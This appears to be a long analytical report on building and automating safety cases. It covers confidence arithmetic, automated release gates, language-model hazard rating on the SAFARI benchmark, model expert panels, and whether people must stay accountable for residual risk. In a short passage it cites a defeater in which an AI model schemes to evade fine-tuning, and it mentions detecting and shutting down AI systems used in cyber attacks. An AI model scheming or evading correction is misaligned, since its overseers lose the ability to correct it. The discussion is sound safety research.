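The main claim examined was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and they switch the system off within another one. Each smaller claim needs two probabilities: one that it is true given the evidence, and one for the side-claim that justifies relying on that evidence. A final side-claim, that the three smaller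 claims are together enough, needs a seventh. Experts or language models must supply these probabilities.

The product method multiplies them. If all seven equal p, a confidence of 95 per cent requires:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 − p. Overall confidence is at least 1 minus the total:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Either way, each component needs a confidence of about 99.3 per cent. Putting 0.993 back into the formulas gives 0.993⁷ = 0.952 for the product and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951 for the sum of doubts. The two methods differ more when confidence is lower:

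| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.8% | 30% |
| 95% | 69.8% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product needs it. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on overall confidence however the doubts are related, because any overlap makes the sum count some doubt twice. The doubts in the seven-day claim do overlap, since monitoring, updating and switching off may depend on the same team and budget. If all seven doubts came true together or not at all, components at 99.3 per cent would give an overall confidence of 99.3 per cent rather than 95.

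A shared cause of failure therefore has opposite effects in the two calculations. A collision requires every barrier to fail, so if barriers tend to fail together, a collision is more likely than the product of their failure probabilities. A safety case of this kind holds only if every component holds, which is also more likely than the product of the individual probabilities when components tend to fail together. A program that multiplies by default can understate the risk in the first calculation and overstate it in the second.

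Barrett and colleagues think a confidence of 99.3 per cent would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in this fragment. It's hard to see, for instance, how anyone could be that sure of detecting a new type of attack within a day. A complete case is also much larger, and with 100 independent components, each would need a confidence of about 99.95 per cent for the whole case to reach 95 per cent.

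Both methods also tend to give a more thorough case a lower total. If a team divides a vague claim into ten precise ones, each new doubt lowers the total, even though the argument may now be better. A team could therefore pass a 95 per cent gate more easily by writing a shorter case. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method the calculation follows, allow assessors to compensate for this by adjusting the result by hand. Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. They suggest that separate lines of evidence for the same claim could legitimately raise confidence, provided they rely on different mechanisms.

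Bloomfield and Rushby advise using these probabilities mainly for less critical systems. The calculation can still help a team decide which doubts to investigate first. Software can also enforce a simpler rule from the same method: while a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it challenges and every claim above it count as unsupported. A gate using this rule would block a case with an unresolved defeater even if the calculated confidence were 99.9 per cent.

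### When a gate does better than case-by-case judgement

Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them. If a faulty update made the hospital's scan program label every head scan "routine", a committee that met on Monday would be too late to help patients scanned on Saturday. An automated gate that monitored the share of scans labelled "urgent" could suspend the program within hours. In software development, Zhao estimates that a pipeline could check a full safety case in seconds, and it only needs to recheck the parts that a change affects.

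A gate also produces the same result for the same inputs. Two managers might disagree about whether an error rate of 5 per cent matters, and the same manager might be stricter after a recent accident. An organisation can run a written rule on last year's cases to see which releases it would have stopped, which is much harder to do with a manager's judgement. Applicants also know what to expect when the rules are stable. MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication, reports that FedRAMP intends to keep its current rules stable until the end of 2028.

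A gate can also help people resist commercial pressure. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write safety cases for their own systems may reason towards the conclusion they want. A team about to miss a launch date can usually find some reason to discount a bad result. If someone outside the team must sign off on any change to the limit, the team has to make that argument openly.

The pressure can also affect the choice of test. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, developers test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. The model then passes the gate under the rules, but the evidence is misleading. An organisation therefore has to protect the choice of test as well as the limit, for example by having outsiders review both before anyone sees a result.

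A gate is easiest to justify when similar decisions recur often, the measurement closely tracks the harm, and a mistaken stop does little harm. An underwater vehicle that surfaces unnecessarily loses some time, whereas a car that stops unnecessarily in a fast lane may cause a crash. Case-by-case judgement is better when a decision is unlike earlier ones, because a person can consider facts that the rules don't cover. An organisation can also combine the two by letting the gate block a release but not approve one.

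### What people choose before the gate runs

Suppose hospital B wants a gate that suspends the scan program when its risk becomes too high. Its staff would have to make these choices first:

1. They choose the hazards. A gate that covers only missed urgent findings will never respond to harm from delays further down the queue.

2. They choose what to measure. Radiologists could reread 1,000 scans a month and count the misses, but at one miss in 5,000 scans they would find none in about four months out of five. The hospital might have to watch something more frequent, such as the share of scans labelled "urgent", and show that changes in it do signal missed findings.

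3. They choose how to combine the measurements. If the hospital measures the staff's catch rate only on weekdays, the calculation will understate the risk at weekends.

4. They set the limits, including how much evidence of a breach is enough to act on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, describe quantitative thresholds as proxies for acceptable safety, so somebody has to justify the link between the number and the harm. ReSonAte's simulations could not supply this justification, because its developers assumed that an acceptable rate for each class of severity already existed.

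5. They state the conditions under which the gate is valid, such as the version of the program, the type of scanner and the number of radiologists on duty. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may update a model without notice, which can make earlier evidence invalid. In FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025), the claim that automation could handle most of an assessment applied only to "simple cloud-native services", not to every system a provider might run.

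6. They decide when the evidence expires. FedRAMP lets an assessor bring an out-of-date initial assessment up to date by reviewing only what has changed, but not if the assessment is more than nine months old.

7. They choose what happens when the gate closes. Hospital B could go back to reading scans in order of arrival, but on a Saturday with one radiologist on duty, that might delay urgent patients more than the faulty program would.

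## Using language models to rate hazards and review safety cases

A language model can suggest in seconds which hazards a gate should cover, how to rate them and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the hospital scan program, it might list the hazard that a scan showing a brain haemorrhage gets the label "routine", rate it as rare but severe, and describe the remaining risk as acceptable because radiologists take a second look. Each of these statements needs its own test, because a model that suggests sensible hazards may still rate them badly.

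### Proposing hazards

Certified safety engineers produced the 3,000 hazard analyses in the *SAFARI* benchmark during workshops for real car projects. All concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force the driver did not ask for. The cases differ in nine details, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the position of other road users. For 1,000 test cases, nine language models had to describe what could happen, what harm would follow and who was at risk.

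Another model graded the answers against the engineers' own text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 answers, its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers. Of the 18 combinations of tested model and prompt, 16 scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of events was only 0.20. A description can therefore be plausible and still leave out much of what the engineers thought important.

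In one case, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description included a straight road and a collision with the vehicle ahead, but not the slope or the gap. The car was travelling at 40 km/h and the other vehicle at 20 km/h, so without the malfunction the car would have taken about six seconds to close the gap. An engineer needs to know the size of the gap to judge whether the driver could brake in time.

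A model may also skip hazards that are tedious to list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) address this by using ordinary code to decide which questions the model must answer. Their tool uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For example, an infusion pump's controller might fail to stop the flow of a drug, stop it when the patient needs it, stop it too late, or keep it stopped for too long. The code creates four slots for every command of every controller, one for each of these types of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Five controllers with four commands each would produce 80 slots.

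However, the model itself proposes the controllers and commands, so a model that proposes few of them gets few slots. For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list may contain more real hazards or more trivial ones, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague words ("adequate"), overconfident phrases ("certification-ready") and standards missing from a reference list. If a check finds an error, the tool does not produce a report for distribution unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it. These checks catch bad writing and some invented sources, but a clearly written hazard with a real citation can still have the wrong severity rating.

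Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on a description of itself and searched the results for keywords matching 29 safety rules for such tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 of the rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered 15. This suggests that stronger models identify more safety issues, although a keyword search is a crude measure. Including the full set of rules in the prompt seemed to increase coverage sharply in an early run, but not when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings.

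A separate experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations. Adding 21 of the rules to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. None of these experiments compared a severity or probability rating with an expert's.

### How one wrong rating changes the safety class

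*SAFARI* does make that comparison. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, asks engineers to give each hazardous event three ratings:

- Exposure, from 0 to 4, is how often the car is in the situation in which the event could occur.
- Severity, from 0 to 3, is how badly the event could injure people.
- Controllability, from 0 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A higher number means less control.

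A table in the standard converts the ratings into a safety class. If any rating is 0, the event needs no safety class and ordinary quality management is enough. Otherwise, the table gives the same result as adding the three numbers:

| Sum of the ratings | Safety class |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | None |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D, with the strictest requirements |

In one *SAFARI* case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure 4, severity 3 and controllability 1, which add up to 8 and put the event in class B. A model gave the same ratings for exposure and severity but rated controllability 3, which raised the sum to 10 and the class to D.

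The model's controllability rating seems to reflect how bad a collision would be, not the chance of avoiding it. Even at a steady 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to travel 33 metres, and it was already slowing down. With the other two ratings fixed, a controllability of 2 would have given class C, and a controllability of 0 would have given no class. Even if a program adds the ratings correctly, the result depends on a judgement about what a driver can do in three seconds.

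This error was on the cautious side. If nobody corrected it, the carmaker would spend more on safety than its engineers thought necessary. An error in the other direction could remove safety requirements from a dangerous function.

### How well models rated the hazards

*SAFARI* tested two prompts on each model. Both included three similar cases with the engineers' answers. With one, the model answered directly, and with the other, it wrote out its reasoning first.

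The simplest measure of the results is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gave the same class as the engineers. A poor model can still have high accuracy when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of 100 hazards need no class and ten each belong to classes A, B and C. A model that always answered "no class" would be right 70 per cent of the time but would miss every hazard that needed a class.

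Macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are right, and recall is the share of the hazards in that class that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across the classes. The model that always answers "no class" has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1 for that answer, which gives an F1 of 0.82. It scores 0 for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.21. The best macro-F1 any model achieved for the safety class in *SAFARI* was 0.261.

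The best accuracy, 53.3 per cent, came from a different model with a different prompt. The table compares these two models and a simple rule that uses no language model.

| | Severity (macro-F1) | Controllability (macro-F1) | Safety class (macro-F1) | Safety class (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 0.514 | 0.216 | 0.261 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5, written reasoning | 0.245 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 21.4% |
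| Qwen3.5-122B, direct answer | 0.509 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, written reasoning | 0.238 | 0.081 | 0.247 | 53.3% |
| Simple rule | 0.444 | 0.145 | 0.171 | Not reported |

Qwen's accuracy more than doubled when it wrote out its reasoning, even though its ratings of severity and controllability got worse. Its accuracy probably rose because it answered "no class" more often, which is a common label in the data. When all nine models wrote out their reasoning, the share of class A, B and C hazards they wrongly rated "no class" rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. For class C, the strictest class that the engineers assigned in these cases, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. A carmaker that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could therefore choose one that leads the model to wrongly rate far more of the serious hazards "no class".

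The experiment tested only the effect of asking the models to write out their reasoning, and some of them also reason internally before they answer, so the result does not show that reasoning is harmful in general. Asking for written reasoning usually improved the models' estimates of how long the car has to deal with a fault before the fault causes harm, and it cut Qwen's average error by nearly half.

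The simple rule gives the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. For controllability, it gives a 2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and a 0 otherwise. The rule beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the safety class and 13 on controllability, but lost to all 18 on exposure. A company that wants to use a model for ratings could first check whether the model beats a similar rule.

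*SAFARI* covers only one malfunction, so models might do better or worse on brakes or steering. Its labels are unevenly distributed, which leaves fewer cases for judging performance on the rarer classes. The test included no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5 and no Claude model. Later models may rate hazards better, but stronger general models did not always do better on the benchmark. With direct answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.208 on the safety class, while the lighter DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 0.259. The researchers did not train any of the models on the 1,600 cases set aside for training. Doing so might have taught the models more of the engineers' conventions than three examples could.

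The engineers' labels are also judgements. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. They were checking existing entries, which probably made agreement easier, and the figure covers written descriptions as well as ratings. A model that matched 90 per cent of the safety classes might therefore be about as good as an engineer. When a model matches 53 per cent, disagreement between engineers is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

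### Using models as a panel of experts

Organisations often ask experts to estimate probabilities that cannot be measured directly, such as the chance that a ransomware attack on a particular hospital will succeed. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates with their reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and revise their estimates. Three rounds usually take three to four months. Several research groups have tried replacing the experts with language models that play different professional roles.

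Barrett and colleagues built an early version to supply probabilities for the confidence arithmetic in safety cases. They gave 40 roles to 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, which made estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, so events to which it gave a 70 per cent chance, for example, happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is a limited test. If 40 per cent of all the questions turned out to be "yes", a forecaster who answered "40 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

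The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the safety case on cyber attacks. The panel gave a probability of 67 per cent to the defeater that developers have a reason not to shut their systems down, and 19 per cent to the defeater that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning. The other six estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the panel gives similar answers when asked again, but doesn't show whether they are right. The variation is also large for a calculation in which every component needed about 99.3 per cent confidence.

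In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly with newer models, starting with quantities they could check. Published cybersecurity benchmarks report how often various AI agents succeed, so they hid one result and asked a panel of five roles to predict it from the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Guessing the average of the remaining results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The linear correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.91 to 0.98.

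Most of this skill came from knowing which agents were in the test. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Using the names is sensible, since an expert would do the same. But predicting how a known AI agent will score on a fixed test is probably easier than predicting what a criminal will do to a hospital's network.

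The researchers also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, led by Malcolm Murray, two human panels estimated how likely people were to succeed in writing malware with help from AI. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Both models were therefore closer to the first panel than the second panel was, although nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

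A ransomware study led by Steve Barrett showed how a small ambiguity can mislead a panel. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. In each model panel, four of the five members started from 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6 per cent of the human median. An analyst who looked only at the final number might have missed the mistake, and every calculation using that number would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

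The panels differed more from human experts on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. Both models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 in a study of human experts. The estimates differed even though the models may have been trained on that study, which was published before their training data ended.

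Agreement within a model panel can also give false reassurance. On the ransomware questions, answers from five roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they read the summary. When the same role ran on different models, the answers still differed by 4.4 points. Adding more roles to one model is therefore a poor substitute for asking independent experts. On the benchmark questions, panel members' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round differences and disagreement between models, which are better indicators of uncertainty than the panel's final spread.

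Analysts can rerun a model panel whenever the evidence changes. Adding observations published after the original ice-sheet study lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11 to 28 per cent. A company could update the probabilities in a safety case in the same way without reassembling its experts. It could also keep some human estimates for comparison, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does by running a human panel alongside a simulated one.

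### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may spend so long finding the argument that they mainly check its presentation. A language model could help if it found real weaknesses in the reasoning.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them into prompts, and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some faults, but they also made things up and gave advice too general to be useful. The paper concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

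The three numerical measures were how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. A review could score well on all three and still miss a flaw that would cause an accident. A more direct test would put known flaws into full-length safety cases and count the flaws the models found and the false alarms they raised. All four models are now old, so the results may understate what current models can do.

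Two NASA researchers had already questioned the evidence for such tools. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight included a study of how well this worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown it to be effective.

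Some studies quizzed the models. One asked how many elements a common diagram for safety arguments contains, but the answer is in online manuals, and a model that knows the notation may still be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Other studies compared a model's output with work by people. In one, a model looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had found. However, the examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating text from that data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what a real aircraft project requires.

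Graydon and Lehman also question what counts as a useful defeater. Some published examples, such as a power failure, are ordinary hazards that a safety analysis should find anyway. A model that suggests them may look productive without adding anything to the existing process.

Later studies deal with some of these objections. *SAFARI* uses companies' own records instead of textbook examples, and the models' ratings were poor. Lorenz and Fritz included two human studies published after the models' training data ended, and the models' estimates were often close to the experts'. Graydon and Lehman's view that language models produce text without regard for truth therefore does not settle how accurate a model will be on a particular task.

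Graydon and Lehman's point about the whole process still holds. An engineer who checks a model's argument is doing a different job from one who writes the argument, and may do it less well, partly because it is tempting to rely on the tool. Researchers should therefore compare engineers who use the model with engineers who don't. Graydon and Lehman also suggest a cheaper alternative that researchers should test, giving the engineer a checklist of common defeaters. They doubt that models will save much money, because thinking through a safety case is harder than typing it.

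The Digital Safety Case, a tool made by the engineering company AtkinsRéalis and already used on defence projects, has a narrower purpose. It searches design documents and operating procedures for evidence that supports each claim. In an interview with Grant Powell for BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, the company's staff stressed that the tool does not write content or make decisions, and that it reports when it cannot find evidence. They said safety engineers had reported saving about 20 per cent of their time. This figure comes from the company and does not measure how often the tool misses evidence against a claim.

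### Medical-device files and the risk that remains

The ISO 14971 standard requires manufacturers of medical devices to estimate and evaluate risks, check that their controls work, explicitly judge the residual risk, and use information from devices already on the market. Much of this work is keeping documents consistent, which makes it attractive to automate.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing prompts, 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them, and only 15 relied mainly on retrieving information from stored documents. Few of the papers dealt directly with medical devices, where retrieval matters because the important facts are often in a company's private test reports and complaint files, which are unlikely to be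 in a public model's training data.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was the most common subject, with 29 papers. In a typical FMEA, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. In an invented example, experts score the late detection of a blocked infusion tube 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, which gives 180. If a model gave the same scores except for a 2 for likelihood, the result would be 90. A company that acted only on results above 100 would then not address the problem.

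Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore argue that scores and residual-risk judgements from a model should be candidates for expert review. Their proposed system would store each candidate with its sources, assumptions, automated checks and review status. A reviewer could then see, for instance, whether a low likelihood came from the company's complaint records or had no source. When the device changed, the system would flag the affected entries for a new review. The researchers have outlined how to evaluate this system on unpublished cases but have not reported results.

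None of the experiments described here tested a model's ability to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 assigns a safety class before engineers design the safety measures it requires, so even a perfect score on *SAFARI* would only show that a model can rate inherent risk. The model panels estimated probabilities and other quantities, and the safety-case reviewers commented on arguments.

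A test of that judgement would also need a different answer key. Hospitals A and B had the same program and the same miss rate, but the extra check was clearly worth buying only at B. To test a model on that decision, researchers would have to give it each hospital's catch rate, costs, alternatives and chosen value for averting a harm. They could then measure how often its decisions matched those of the people in charge, but a match would not prove that the decision was right.

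## Deciding what a person must remain responsible for

Even if a language model had made the same choice as the two hospitals' managers in a thousand past decisions about residual risk, there would still be arguments for making a person responsible for the next one. Whoever accepts a risk should understand it, somebody has to answer for any harm, software has no authority to impose a risk on other people, and people may notice dangers that nobody described to the software. Only some of these arguments require a person to approve each case.

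### Understanding the risk

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises a principle that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies to nuclear facilities. His argument has roughly this form:

1. A person who accepts a residual risk takes responsibility for the decision.
2. People can properly take that responsibility only if they understand the relevant risks well enough to make a valid decision.
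3. Having a complete and consistent safety case does not guarantee that they understand them.
4. An organisation that automates its safety case must therefore still make sure that the person who accepts the risk understands it.

Bloomfield follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom understanding means being able to use what one knows to reason, explain and act. To understand the risk, a manager at hospital A must be able not just to recite "one miss in 5,000 scans" but to work out, for example, that harms might rise from 0.4 to 3 a year if low-priority scans had to wait over the weekend. She doesn't need to know how the neural network works, because Elgin accepts simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose. But the manager needs evidence that her account fits the real hospital, because a false account can also be consistent.

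Bloomfield therefore asks whether an automated tool helps people produce, maintain and review documents, and whether those documents help people understand the hazards, assumptions and uncertainties. A tool can do well on the first question and badly on the second. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) makes a related point about effort. An engineer learns little from spending a day reformatting tables, so automating that work is useful. If she spends the day finding out why two test results conflict, she may learn something she needs for the decision, which she could miss if a tool resolved the conflict for her.

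Bloomfield calls the possible result "epistemic debt", a term he borrows from a study of novice programmers who used AI. The programmers could build working programs faster than they developed the understanding needed to correct and maintain them. In assurance, a team might generate a new safety case every week for a year and then find, when a sensor fails, that nobody knows which claims relied on it. The team may not notice the debt building up, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield's extension of the idea to assurance is a plausible hypothesis, and he describes his work as preliminary.

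His own research tool assembles a safety case from reusable "theories", which are formal rules for breaking a claim into smaller ones. He hopes that reviewers could concentrate on whether each theory is valid and relevant, and has listed five doubts about this kind of automation:

- A language model may produce a plausible case with errors that reviewers find hard to detect.
- In a field where nobody has written suitable theories, the tool would save no effort.
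- Understanding a theory well enough to validate it may be as hard as reviewing the whole case.
- Reviewers who receive a finished case may discuss and challenge it less than people who build up an argument together.
- The case may be consistent but have lost touch with how the system operates in practice.

The doubt about discussion would apply even if the tool made no mistakes. Bloomfield has some evidence for the doubt about losing touch with practice. He used the language model Gemini Pro to translate 285 real safety claims into simple logical statements and then back into English. The meaning survived in 249 cases and changed or disappeared in the other 36 (13 per cent). In one of these, the model dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations". Reading the English version helped reveal such losses, but a reader could miss an error if the model translated its own mistake back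 faithfully.

The main objection is that people already rely successfully on systems they do not understand. A development lead at a company that makes airline crew-planning software made this point to Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Airlines have used optimisation programs for decades without being able to see how they reach their results, and judge them by measuring outcomes. On this view, a manager should prefer a gate with a good record to a worse one she can explain.

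This works well when results arrive quickly and mistakes are reversible. The same development lead found AI most valuable for replanning in real time, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Residual risk often involves much rarer harm. Hospital A expects 0.4 harms a year, so if its true rate doubled, it would still have about a 45 per cent chance of seeing no harm in the next year. Its managers cannot wait for outcomes to show that the program has become more dangerous, so they need to understand what could make it more dangerous. For frequent, small and reversible losses, such as wrong refunds, a good record can replace much of this understanding.

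### Answering for the harm

When a system injures somebody, the victim can reasonably expect an explanation, compensation and a change that prevents a repeat. A program can generate an explanation, but it cannot pay compensation, lose its job or feel bound by a promise. A person or an organisation must therefore answer for the harm, however accurate the program is. *TSAssistant* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing the safety of potential drug targets, reports that regulatory guidance requires experts to be accountable for safety decisions. It concludes that full automation would be inappropriate "regardless of performance".

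But naming somebody can be unfair if that person had no real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system's makers. Suppose the scan program labels a brain haemorrhage "routine" on a Saturday, and the only radiologist on duty accepts the label along with 200 others. The hospital's records would show that she approved it, even though she had no time to check.

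Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that suppliers of AI agents tell users to check the agent's work but rarely give them the means to do it well. An agent can produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and users who face repeated requests for approval stop paying close attention. Users' skills may also decline. Here Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has for when it fails. Their position paper collects other people's research and does not measure how common the problem is.

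The best reply is to hold a different person accountable. The radiologist could not delay the release, buy the extra check or hire a colleague for the weekend, but the manager who set the rota may have been able to do all three. The standard definition of a risk owner requires accountability and authority. Even the manager may be unable to inspect or change the supplier's model, but she can refuse to use it.

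Accountability requires a person with control over the system, but that person need not approve every output. A bank can answer for a million automated payments without anyone approving each one, provided that somebody has the power to change or stop the process.

### Imposing a risk on other people

A third argument concerns who has the right to decide:

1. Accepting a residual risk often exposes people who did not choose it.
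2. How much risk they should bear depends on values as well as facts.
3. Only people or institutions with recognised authority, who answer to those affected, should make that choice for others.
4. Software has no such authority, so it should not make the choice.

Test results can show how many patients the scan program helps and how many it harms, but they can't show how much harm to some patients is justified by the benefit to others.

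A rule that an organisation publishes in advance may be more legitimate than an official's discretion in each case. Patients, for example, can read a hospital's rule, argue about it before it affects them and check that the hospital applies it equally. An official who decides case by case may favour articulate patients or become stricter after a newspaper story, and outsiders may never find out. HSE's planning thresholds also let builders and residents know in advance what advice to expect.

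But publishing a rule does not give the people who wrote it the right to choose it. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) shows how many value choices a rule can contain. The paper, from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes a protocol for deciding which jobs to automate. After a test of financial benefit, the protocol scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing expertise that is hard to write down, being less able to recover from failures, having to bring people back if regulators require it, and losing trust. A person stays involved if any score is at least 0.70 or if the weighted average is at least 0.60. The second threshold covers jobs with several moderate risks.

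The weights in the average are 0.30 for expertise, 0.25 for recovery, 0.30 for regulation and 0.15 for trust. Suppose, with invented scores, that a job rates 0.50, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.65 on these risks:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.59

The protocol would automate this job. If all four risks had equal weight, the average would be 0.60, and a person would have to supervise the software. The job is the same in both calculations, so the outcome depends on how much weight somebody gave to trust.

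Rodríguez Arias and colleagues openly describe the weights as a governance choice, reached by consensus within the laboratory, and say that the figures are not official bank policy. Customers and staff who read the protocol could see exactly what to dispute, which is harder with a manager's unexplained decision. But if the bank adopted the weights without consulting them, it would still be choosing on their behalf. The limit that HSE derived from Canvey Island has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because Parliament and ministers took part in the decision behind it.

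The legitimacy argument therefore supports making people responsible for choosing the values in a rule. It is a weaker reason to have someone approve every result, except where a rule might treat an unusual person unfairly and that person needs somebody who can make an exception.

### Noticing what the software leaves out

A program's risk estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed, so it can make a system look safer than it is. The argument from novelty is that an organisation needs people who know the system and its setting, because they may recognise such a hazard. A nurse, for instance, might notice that a new scanner shows its warning in a corner of the screen that a trolley usually hides.

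Bloomfield informally tested part of this idea by asking ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a report from HARDENS, a project that used formal methods to check a digital system. Both models found similar core problems, such as unreliable tools and incomplete requirements, and each listed some that the other missed. Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although both found the general class it belonged to. The test relied on one expert's judgement, covered one report and used models that are now old.

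He also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. For two lists of defeaters:

estimated total = length of list 1 × length of list 2 ÷ number on both lists

Two lists of 30 and 20 defeaters with 12 in common suggest a total of 50, of which the lists together contain 38. Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 from a list of 40, but he called the result speculative and not meaningful in itself. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Models with similar training data may produce lists that overlap more than those of independent reviewers, which would make the formula underestimate the total. The exercise also doesn't show that people would have found the missing defeaters.

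Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers develop judgement by investigating incidents and seeing how their predictions turn out. This experience helps them recognise, for example, that an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but could be critical in the home of a person with dementia. Siddique doubts that giving a model more documents would fully replace this experience, though his paper presents a theory, not an experiment.

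Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why the problem may be worse with AI. Developers often cannot specify exactly what an AI system should do or see how it reaches a decision, which makes its hazards hard to analyse in advance. Operators may therefore have to diagnose faults as they appear. This shows that somebody needs to notice new problems, but not that operators are good at it.

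People often miss new dangers too. Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that our first impulse is to force an unprecedented event into familiar categories. Siddique adds that engineers who begin with an AI-generated list may spend most of their time checking it instead of looking for what it omits. He estimates the share at 60 to 70 per cent but did not measure it.

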